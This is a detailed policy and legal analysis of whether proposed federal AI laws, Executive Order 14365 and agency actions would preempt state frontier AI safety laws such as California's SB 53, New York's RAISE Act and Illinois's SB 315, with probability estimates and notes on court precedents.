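On catastrophic risk, the White House asks only that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. This would place no duty on the companies. The White House also opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI. PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reported that some safety advocates wanted Senator Blackburn and other influential Republicans to hold out for more.

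Blackburn had released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the framework. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally reflected the framework's priorities but differed notably on copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

### What "specifically regulating" would mean in court

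The preemption clause in the draft Great American AI Act is Section 121, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would bar states from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deploying a model, including training it, changing its weights, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

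No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no court has interpreted it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, places its scope between those of two phrases that courts have interpreted. "Relating to" would preempt any state law with a connection or reference to AI. "Expressly regulates", from the federal law on junk email, covers only laws whose text names the subject. Since Congress would have chosen neither phrase, Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice.

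The main precedent for this is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which involved the Federal Meat Inspection Act. The Act bars states from going beyond federal rules for slaughterhouses. California regulated how slaughterhouses handled pigs that could not walk and banned the sale of meat from those pigs. The state defended the ban as a rule about sales, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defense because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. The Court reasoned that otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way.

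The same reasoning could apply to AI laws that never mention development. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer a chatbot that will discuss sex with a child. If a company can comply only by retraining the model, this rule about offering a product in effect regulates training. Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly preempt Texas's AI law, which bans developing systems for certain purposes, and California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data. The draft might also preempt chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

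The precedent doesn't settle the matter, because the meat law's preemption clause is broader than "specifically regulating", as Bullock concedes. In the same opinion, the Court also distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which it described as working "at a remove" from the activities the federal law governs. A state could say the same of a chatbot law that a company can satisfy with a filter on the finished product. Bullock's argument seems right for a law that companies can satisfy only by retraining, but much weaker if they can comply another way.

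Others read the clause more narrowly. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) expects many state laws to be unaffected, including those on companion bots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* takes a middle position. It says a law on how companies offer chatbots would probably survive, but one that forces changes in training or design is harder to classify. A few commentators think the clause would reach only the three frontier safety laws and future ones like them. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which names AB 2013 and part of a California watermarking law as laws the draft would preempt.

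SB 53 would probably lose its main duties on any of these readings. Trahan's office puts the three frontier laws in a separate category that the draft would "federalize", but the clause has no such category, and a state could enforce neither a federalized law nor a preempted one. California could argue that SB 53 requires developers to describe their safety tests but not to run any, but this would probably fail because SB 53 also requires them to follow what they have published, including their commitments about testing before release.

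Some smaller parts of the state laws are more likely to survive preemption. A duty to report accidents involving a released model applies after deployment, and the draft preserves state rules on post-deployment activity. Whistleblower protections regulate employment. The severability clauses in SB 53 and SB 315 would help keep these parts in force if other parts are preempted.

The disagreement over breadth has mattered more politically. Bullock thinks the great majority of the AI safety community, along with groups such as child safety advocates, would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced state frontier laws with federal ones and left other laws alone.

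### What the June draft would put in place

The draft is stricter than the state laws in several ways. Large developers would have to retain a licensed auditor to report every six months on whether they had complied and whether their protections were adequate. SB 315 requires only a yearly audit of compliance. The draft would also close a gap in the state laws by counting theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody had been hurt. However, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft leaves out a model's deception of its own developer and adopts California's deadline for most incident reports, which is the longest of the three.

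The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for frameworks. Bullock cites xAI as an example of why this is needed. The company complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

The three-year limit on preemption is only partly reassuring because, as DLA Piper points out, the federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years. If Congress then did nothing, the state laws would probably become enforceable again, and developers would return to state rules that had not been enforced since before their current models existed. If Congress renewed the preemption but let the duties lapse, developers would have neither set of rules. A company planning a five-year security program would therefore have to guess whether the preemption will end and whether the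 federal duties will.

Preemption would also stop states from going beyond their current laws. Bullock thinks losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029 would be worse than losing the current ones, because states meant the current laws as a foundation. He calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written.

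### Whether "new substantive obligations" spares existing laws

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23 as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill drops the test based on development. It would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, and reporting of safety incidents.

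Those areas closely match the main duties of SB 53. However, the bill does not define "new". The word could plausibly mean later than the federal act, in which case all three state laws would survive. It could also mean additional to what federal law requires, in which case predating the act would not protect them.

Three points favor the first meaning of "new". It is the ordinary sense of the word. The sponsors also removed language in the June draft that barred states from "continuing in effect" their existing laws. And the word "new" would seem unnecessary if the clause also covered old obligations.

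The timetable also suggests that the bill would not void existing state laws on enactment. The bill sets no separate start date for preemption, so the clause would take effect on enactment, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. If the existing state laws fell on the first day, neither level of government would require a framework for months. Congress could have intended that, but it would be odd if the aim was to strengthen safety rules.

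The best evidence for the other meaning comes from the bill's sponsor. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The ban on enforcement also fits existing laws more naturally, though it could refer to laws that a state adopts later in defiance of the act. A company that had to comply with both SB 53 and a nearly identical federal law would also gain little of the uniformity that the sponsors promise.

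A court that relies mainly on the text would have good grounds to find that the existing laws are not preempted, while one more interested in purpose would probably find that they are. Judges give a sponsor's summary limited weight, but they would find it awkward to hold that a clause doesn't cover the three laws it was written for. The odds that the existing laws would survive look close to even, and Congress could settle the question by adding a few words, such as "enacted after the date of this Act".

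Even the favorable reading would freeze the state laws roughly where they are. New York's new office could not add reporting duties by regulation. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so if the federal act passed in 2027, a developer could argue that they were a new obligation.

The clause also leaves room for some stricter laws. It would not cover a state law requiring developers to keep model weights behind a specified level of security, because that is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. A developer could still claim implied preemption, and would cite the savings clause, which protects state rules on deployment only if they put no substantive obligations on model development. But a law that directly required a safeguard would have a better argument for survival than SB 53, which has developers write down their safeguards, a lighter requirement that helped it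 pass.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The federal duties are more demanding than the state ones. Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and no state law now sets any. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but each day is a separate violation, so a developer that ignored its framework for a year could owe $365 million. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, and incidents include stolen weights and deception by a model, even if no one is injured.

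The largest developers would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their protections keep a model's catastrophic risk below its expected benefits. If the assessor found that they did not, the developer would have to explain how it planned to respond. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the assessor's advice, but the assessor must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model.

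The FRONTIER Act's duties and its preemption clause cover different sets of companies. Under the act, a large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. A lab with few customers and a huge training budget would be covered, even if it fell below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would have state framework duties today but no federal framework duties. Because the preemption clause applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, that company could lose its state duties and be left with only the lighter federal ones.

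Trahan's revisions of November 19 would remove most of these problems by making the federal requirements a floor, leaving stricter state rules in force. If the rest of the bill stayed the same, California's 15-day deadline would matter little, because developers would have to meet the federal 72-hour deadline anyway. The swap clauses in the state laws could then limit duplication. Illinois, for example, could plausibly accept compliance with the FRONTIER Act in place of its own act, because the two require very similar yearly compliance audits.

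The SAFE AI Act can't be judged in the same way yet. An outline may include a promise to preserve state authority or set one national standard, but a bill's effect can depend heavily on a single adjective in the final text, as the FRONTIER Act shows.

### Who supports preemption, and at what price

The R Street Institute welcomed the White House framework's call for one national standard in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, called the framework "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech".

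The June draft had support from two more Republicans and two more Democrats in the House, but the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

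The FRONTIER Act was better received than the June version. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. AVERI's approval is unsurprising because the bill is built around audits, but Purser had publicly raised concerns about the June version. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, defended the bill's "clear, uniform" standards in a release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

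State officials would lose control of the rules but could still help enforce them. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports and could sue for violations, though a federal suit over the same violation would block or pause the state's. This is a larger role than the 2025 moratorium offered the 40 attorneys general who opposed it, but it may not be enough for California and New York, which would be giving up their own laws.

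OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in March 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September but said it would prefer a federal standard. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

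Developers may now have another reason to want a federal law. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which, Bullock writes, in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through a procedure with time limits, a hearing and court review. No state law can offer developers that protection. The procedure would also limit what the president can do, which may make the bill less attractive to the White House.

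### How the midterms change the odds

By the autumn, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23. Like every pending bill, it expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. That includes H.R. 5388, a proposed temporary moratorium that the Congressional Record's *Volume 171, Number 151* (2025) lists among the bills introduced in September 2025. Republicans have a reason to hurry and could still try to attach preemption to a must-pass bill in December, but they would need Democratic votes in the Senate, as they did in 2025.

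Smith describes Democrats as set to hold both chambers in January. Republicans will then be unable to pass a preemption bill on a party-line vote through reconciliation, the route that made the 2025 moratorium possible. Democrats will also chair the Senate Commerce Committee, now led by Ted Cruz, and the House committee that approved the moratorium. A ban on state AI laws that imposes no federal duties is therefore very unlikely before 2029.

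Democrats can't easily impose their own terms either. Their bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto one that only sets a floor, which would take two-thirds of both chambers to override. If nothing passes, the state laws stay in force. That suits most Democrats better than it suits the president, so they can wait and demand large concessions in exchange for preemption.

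A bargain is still possible in which Trump gets a national standard and Democrats get enforceable federal duties stricter than SB 53. Trahan's work with Obernolte shows that some members of both parties want this, and her party will now have more influence over the terms. But the two sides are still far apart. The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard and no new rulemaking body, while the FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary with power to write rules. Trahan's move to a floor in November widens the gap, because states could exceed a floor and the president would not get a single national standard.

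Stock prices are little help in estimating the chances. Smith notes a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms, but the new Congress will also affect data centers and many other things investors care about.

These estimates are rough and rest on judgment. The chance that Congress passes preemption before January 3 is perhaps 2 percent. For 2027 and 2028, a 30 percent chance of some federal frontier safety law seems reasonable, since there is pressure for one but Democrats and the president would have to agree on it. If such a law passes, there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that it displaces the main duties of the existing state laws, because Trump would otherwise have little reason to sign it. Multiplying the last two figures gives 18 percent, and adding the first brings the total chance of federal preemption by statute before the end of 2028 to about 20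 percent. In nearly all of those cases, federal duties would replace the state ones.

The 60 percent figure is the least certain of these. Democrats might insist on Trahan's floor, or both sides might accept wording as ambiguous as "new substantive obligations" and leave the courts to decide what it means. A serious AI accident would make a federal law more likely, but also make Democrats less willing to give up state laws in exchange for a weak federal one.

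## What the executive order of December 2025 can and cannot do

Executive Order 14365 cannot override a state law. President Trump signed it on December 11, 2025, after Congress had twice declined to pass preemption. It tells federal officials to sue states over their AI laws, list the most burdensome laws, withhold broadband money from the states that have them, and look for existing federal powers that might override state laws. By December 2026, officials had carried out only part of this, and SB 53 remained in force. If the order does weaken SB 53 or the RAISE Act, it will most likely be through a grant agreement in which a state promises not to enforce its law.

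### Why an order can't override state law

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and an executive order is none of these. A president can use an executive order to direct the executive branch, but needs power from a statute or the Constitution to change anyone else's legal duties.

The closest precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners. Texas refused because its own rules barred repeat appeals, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Bush could cite treaties, but Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites no statute that lets a president set aside state AI rules. It also requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law".

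Federal agencies are in a stronger position because a valid regulation displaces conflicting state law, but they can act only within the authority Congress has given them. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to override state rules on how phone companies write off equipment, because Congress had left that subject to the states. The legal force of each part of Trump's order therefore depends on the statute behind it.

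A week after the signing, the law firm ZwillGen told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes. A developer that stopped publishing its framework because of the order would violate SB 53 and could not use the order as a defense.

| Part of the order | Deadline | Authority claimed | Progress by December 2026 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
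|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | The Attorney General's power to sue | In place; the Justice Department has gone to court over Colorado's law | Not named in the order |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Commerce's role in telecommunications policy | Overdue, and apparently still unpublished | Within reach as disclosure laws; two House members asked Commerce to examine the RAISE Act |
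| Condition on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | The broadband grant statute | Postponed, possibly until mid-2027 | Depends on Commerce's list |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list, to open a proceeding | None cited in the order | Deadline apparently not yet running | The closest match to their subject |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11, 2026 | The federal ban on deceptive practices | Proposed on July 1, 2026 | A poor fit; the proposal is aimed at Colorado |

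### The task force and Commerce's list

The AI Litigation Task Force's sole job is to challenge state AI laws. The Attorney General can already sue a state whose law conflicts with federal law, so the task force needs no new power, but it needs a legal argument that courts will accept. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally interfere with interstate commerce, or that "existing Federal regulations" preempt them. The preemption argument is hard to use against SB 53 because no federal regulation covers the same subject.

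The Commerce Department's list was supposed to identify which state laws to target. Baker Botts, a law firm, says Commerce would then refer some of those laws to the task force. The statute that the order cites for this gives Commerce a role in telecommunications policy but doesn't let it suspend a state law, so the list would only be an official opinion. Its practical effects would come from other parts of the order, which use the list to cut off broadband money and to start the FCC's deadline.

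The Commerce Department's list must include state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs", which SB 53 does not do. It must also include laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Commerce could easily list SB 53 and the RAISE Act on that ground, because they consist largely of disclosure and reporting duties, but only a court can settle whether those duties are unconstitutional.

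The order names only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In February, two Republican House members asked Commerce to look at New York's RAISE Act as well as Colorado's law (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). According to S&P Global, they complained that the RAISE Act's breadth makes New York a "de facto national regulator".

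The Commerce Department missed its March deadline and did not respond when Axios asked for comment in late April for *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). As of September, the ineligible states had yet to be named.

The order's exemption for child safety laws applies only to the legislation that the White House was to recommend to Congress, although some summaries say simply that the order exempts such laws. The exemptions for data centers and for a state's own use of AI are limited in the same way. None of these exemptions binds the task force or Commerce, and none mentions catastrophic risk.

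### The condition on broadband money

About $21 billion of the BEAD broadband program's $42.45 billion was left over after the Trump administration steered the program toward cheaper technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). States hope to spend these "non-deployment funds" on other things, such as digital literacy training. The order would make any state with a listed AI law ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". This condition doesn't apply to construction money.

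In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, allotted about $1.86 billion to California, $665 million to New York and $1.04 billion to Illinois. California accepted $1.4 billion of its share for deployment in November 2026 (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026), leaving roughly $460 million. The estimates below assume that New York and Illinois have about half of their allotments left over, in line with the national share.

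A new round of construction grants will shrink these amounts. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School told Broadband Breakfast that the round could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, or 27 to 44 percent of the leftover money (*More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). The last column spreads that cost evenly across the states.

| State | Allotment | Left over now | Left over after the new round |
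|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1.86 billion | About $460 million | $260–340 million |
| New York | $665 million | About $330 million | $180–240 million |
| Illinois | $1.04 billion | About $515 million | $290–380 million |

The final column may be too low. Santorelli assumed up to a million new locations, while an NTIA slide deck put the number near 477,000. Even the larger sums are small relative to these states' budgets. For California, $460 million is about 0.14 percent of an annual budget of about $320 billion.

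The Constitution limits the conditions the federal government can attach to money it gives states. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear to the states, and relate to the purpose of the funding, and it must not require anything unconstitutional or amount to coercion. In *Dole*, the Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it rejected a threat to all of a state's existing Medicaid funding, which could be more than a tenth of the state's budget.

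California would probably lose an argument about coercion, because the sum is too small. It has better arguments about clarity and purpose. The states joined BEAD years before anyone tied it to their AI laws, and a plan for managing catastrophic risk has little to do with rural internet. The order seems written to answer the objection about purpose, since it requires NTIA's notice to describe how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws threatens BEAD-funded networks.

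The strongest objection is that Congress set the condition in *Dole*, whereas here the president is adding one to a program that Congress created for another purpose. More than 160 state legislators, most of them Democrats, have argued that section 60102(f) of the 2021 infrastructure act requires Commerce to release the leftover money, according to *State legislators seek release of BEAD non-deployment funds*. The administration can answer that the same section lets NTIA approve additional uses, but that authority does not obviously allow it to exclude a state over an unrelated law.

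A second, broader funding provision directed every federal agency to assess whether it could attach conditions on AI laws to its discretionary grants. A state that already has such a law would sign a "binding agreement" not to enforce it while the grant lasts. This provision comes closest to suspending SB 53, because California would agree by contract not to enforce the law, and no judge would have to find it preempted. But the state could refuse the grant, and agencies would need authority from Congress to impose the condition.

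NTIA has repeatedly postponed the BEAD condition. It announced a delay days before the March deadline (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, then promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026), but the September notice covered only the new construction round. Other uses must wait until NTIA knows what that round will cost. The steps in that round could take up to 277 days, until June 2027. Senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance at the end of September (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

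The dispute over California's broadband construction money suggests how the state might respond to a condition on AI. Consumer advocates had urged it to refuse the $1.4 billion because they feared the terms would in effect nullify its net neutrality law. The state took the money and wrote to Commerce that the terms were vague and did not override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave the letter little weight. California appears willing to accept federal money and contest the conditions later, at the risk that a court could read the agreement the way the administration does.

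### A disclosure standard from the FCC

The order directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. If the FCC could validly adopt such a standard, it might replace the main duties of SB 53 and the RAISE Act with much weaker ones. But the FCC regulates communications networks, and its authority over AI models is doubtful.

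FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has pointed to Sections 253 and 332 of the Communications Act, according to PYMNTS. Section 253 stops states from blocking companies that want to offer telecommunications services, and Section 332 restricts state regulation of mobile services. Carr was already looking for state AI rules "that could be inhibiting this type of infrastructure" before the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*. Companies then urged the FCC to read Section 253 as authority for broad preemption. PYMNTS reports that states opposed this reading, and the National Law Review reports that a group of state attorneys general told the FCC it lacks this power.

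The attorneys general have the better argument. A model that answers questions is not a telecommunications service, and SB 53 doesn't prevent anyone from building a telecommunications network. In a similar case, *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court let the FCC repeal its own net neutrality rules but struck down its blanket ban on state ones, because the agency had given up the authority it needed for such a ban. Section 253 might reach a state law on how phone companies use AI to run their networks, but such a law would have little to do with catastrophic risk.

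The FCC's 90-day deadline to open a proceeding starts only when Commerce identifies the state laws, as Axios noted, so the agency isn't late. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr promised senators only to be "open-minded" about the assignment, according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025). If the FCC opens a proceeding, public comment and a court challenge would follow, so a standard that survives review is unlikely before 2028.

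### The FTC's theory of deception

With its proposed policy statement, the FTC has gone further than any other agency toward claiming that existing federal law preempts state AI laws. The commission approved the nine-page document 2–0, according to PPC Land (2026), and released it nearly four months late. Comments closed on July 31, 2026.

It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The argument has four steps:

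1. Consumers generally expect an AI system to give them accurate answers.
2. A company deceives them if it steers the answers toward some other goal without telling them.
3. This is still deception if the company does it to comply with a state law.
4. A state law that requires such steering therefore conflicts with the federal ban, and is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as an announcement from the FTC (2026) puts it.

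If Colorado's law, for example, leads a company to adjust a model's answers to avoid discriminating against a protected group, the FTC would treat the hidden adjustment as deceptive.

The FTC weakens its own case for preemption in the summary of its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), where it accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. If so, a company could comply with both Colorado's law and the FTC Act by following Colorado's law and disclosing that it does. Courts find a direct conflict when a company cannot obey both laws. Without such a conflict, the FTC would have to show that Colorado's law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted in the FTC Act, and Congress wrote the Act's ban on deception decades before modern AI.

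Critics also deny that the FTC has the power it claims. EPIC, a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can nullify state AI laws. EFF (2026), a digital rights organization, argued in joint comments to the commission that the proposal exceeds the FTC's authority under Section 5 and that the agency cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced. EFF also objected that the FTC would judge which AI answers are accurate enough, which EFF believes would violate the First Amendment.

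EPIC and EFF are probably right about the limits of the FTC's power. The agency could correctly reply that implied preemption needs no express permission from Congress, as *Geier*, the airbag case, shows. But *Geier* depended on a formal regulation, whereas the FTC has offered a policy statement, which the law firm Steptoe describes as guidance rather than a rule. Courts owe such statements little deference. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its approval of drug labels blocked patients' claims under state law. States have also enforced their own bans on deceptive practices alongside the FTC's for decades.

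Even if a court accepted the theory, it would hardly affect SB 53. Colorado's law might push a developer to change what its model tells users, whereas SB 53 only holds the developer to its own safety framework. Suppose a framework commits a company to making its model refuse detailed questions about dangerous viruses. The refusal affects the model's answers, but the company chose it and disclosed it publicly, and on the FTC's reasoning such disclosure can avert deception. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it shares Section 5's aim on that subject.

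The proposal does not affect most safeguards. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) reads it as allowing measures that block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks. A state law that required every model to refuse a list of lawful scientific questions would be more vulnerable to preemption, but none of the three frontier laws does that.

### What the order can achieve without winning in court

Commerce's delay may help the administration. Until there is a list, any state with an AI law has to consider that it might be included, and it has no final decision to challenge in court. But the delay also creates political problems, because states without AI laws are waiting for their money too. Roll Call reported that Republican senators, including Deb Fischer of Nebraska and Jerry Moran of Kansas, had pressed NTIA for another round of grants, and that Fischer also wanted leftover money for farm technology.

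New York is the natural place to look for signs that the order made legislators cautious. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, with an agreement to rewrite it, eight days after Trump signed the order. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* (2026) observes that the rewrite brought the act close to California's law. That weakens the order's first argument, that state laws form a patchwork, so a state worried about federal retaliation might well have made that change.

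There is little evidence that the order caused New York's rewrite. Hochul said she objected to the original bill because it lacked specificity, and SB 53 was available as a model before the order was issued. The final act also keeps the features most likely to attract the Commerce Department's attention. It compels disclosure, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law does, and lets a state office add requirements. The order may have made it easier for Hochul to insist on California's template, but nothing in the text suggests that New York was trying to stay off Commerce's list.

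Other states were not visibly deterred. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, found no indication that the White House had withheld money over an AI law, and reported that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. It attributed their retreat from some of their broadest ideas to governors who thought the bills too onerous. Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, responded to the president's threat by describing the state as "pretty independent."

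California went further in September, when Governor Newsom signed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). States introduced 1,539 AI-related bills in 2026 and enacted 280 of them, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). Some legislators may have dropped bills because of the order, which wouldn't show up in these totals, but any such effect was too small to stop the growth in state AI legislation.

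Colorado's experience also gives states little reason to bargain. The state revised the law that Trump had singled out, and the FTC then criticized the revised version in its proposal. The order gives legislatures no assurance that concessions would end the dispute.

Leaving aside the Justice Department's lawsuits, action under the order has perhaps a 3 percent chance of suspending the main duties of SB 53 or the RAISE Act by the end of 2028. Most of that chance comes from a possible grant agreement, and the rest from an FCC standard that survives in court. The estimate would rise if agencies attached conditions against enforcement to grants much larger than BEAD's remaining funds, such as transportation or research money, although threatening more money would also strengthen the states' argument that they were being coerced. The president who takes office in January 2029 could revoke the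 order, so it may not last as long as a five-year security program.

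## Whether the state laws would survive a constitutional challenge

Most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would probably survive a constitutional challenge. The main danger is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make a company speak, because these laws mostly require companies to publish information. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that California probably cannot make companies publish reports on their climate risks. By the same reasoning, the weakest part of SB 53 is the requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. Incident reporting looks much safer, and the challenges based on interstate commerce and foreign affairs look weak.

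No lawsuit against any of the three laws was known by early December 2026. In July, lawyers warned in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a suit over AB 2013, a different California law that covers training data, could undo them.

The lack of a suit is some reassurance about SB 53, which has been in force since January, but little about New York's law and most of Illinois's, which don't take effect until January 1, 2027. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over AB 2013 three days before it took effect and over Colorado's AI Act less than three months before its start date. A challenge to the New York or Illinois law on the same schedule might only now be in preparation.

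### The Colorado case

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, is the only state AI law that the Justice Department has challenged in court. Enacted in 2024, it would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

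xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* groups the company's arguments into four claims:

- **Free speech.** The act compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' own speech. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports the premise behind this claim, which is that developing an AI model is an "expressive act".
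- **Interstate commerce.** The act regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened trade between states.
- **Vagueness.** The act left key terms unclear. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* lists "algorithmic discrimination" among the terms that xAI said the state had left to its attorney general to define.
- **Equal protection.** The act treated some unequal outcomes as discrimination but exempted unequal treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

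The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Relying only on equal protection, it objected to making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, and to the law's exemption for diversity.

The Justice Department may have been silent on the other claims for a procedural reason. The Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, reported that acting Attorney General Todd Blanche certified the case as one "of general public importance" under Section 902 of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. That section gives the federal government a right to intervene in equal protection cases about race, religion, sex or national origin. The judge allowed the department to intervene the same day. A complaint about interstate commerce would not have given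 it that right.

Colorado's legislature had to adjourn by May 13. On May 14, five weeks after xAI sued, the state replaced the act with a narrower law. The court had not ruled on any of the claims.

The timing does not show that the lawsuits alone caused Colorado to rewrite its act. The state had wanted to change it for two years. Governor Polis asked for revisions when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed its start date. Because the act was due to take effect in June, lawmakers had to decide that spring whether to revise it, even without the lawsuits. The lawsuits probably gave the act's opponents more bargaining power and made another delay less attractive.

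A developer estimating how long a law will last should consider repeal and amendment as well as court defeats. Colorado's original duties would have been gone even if the state had won every claim two years later. A state that expects a long case may prefer to give up the contested part of a law, particularly if the law isn't yet in force and local businesses dislike it.

The frontier laws are less exposed to this kind of pressure. The governors of California and New York settled for modest terms before the laws were final, Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously, and compliance costs large developers little. But if a court blocked one section of SB 53, California might well repeal that section rather than spend years on appeals.

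The Colorado act also differs from the frontier laws in substance. The law firm Akerman contrasts it with Illinois's SB 315, which does not tell developers "what their models should say or do". Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities laws, which make companies disclose information and let the public judge it. A frontier developer can comply with all three frontier laws without changing its model's answers, unless its own framework promises to change them.

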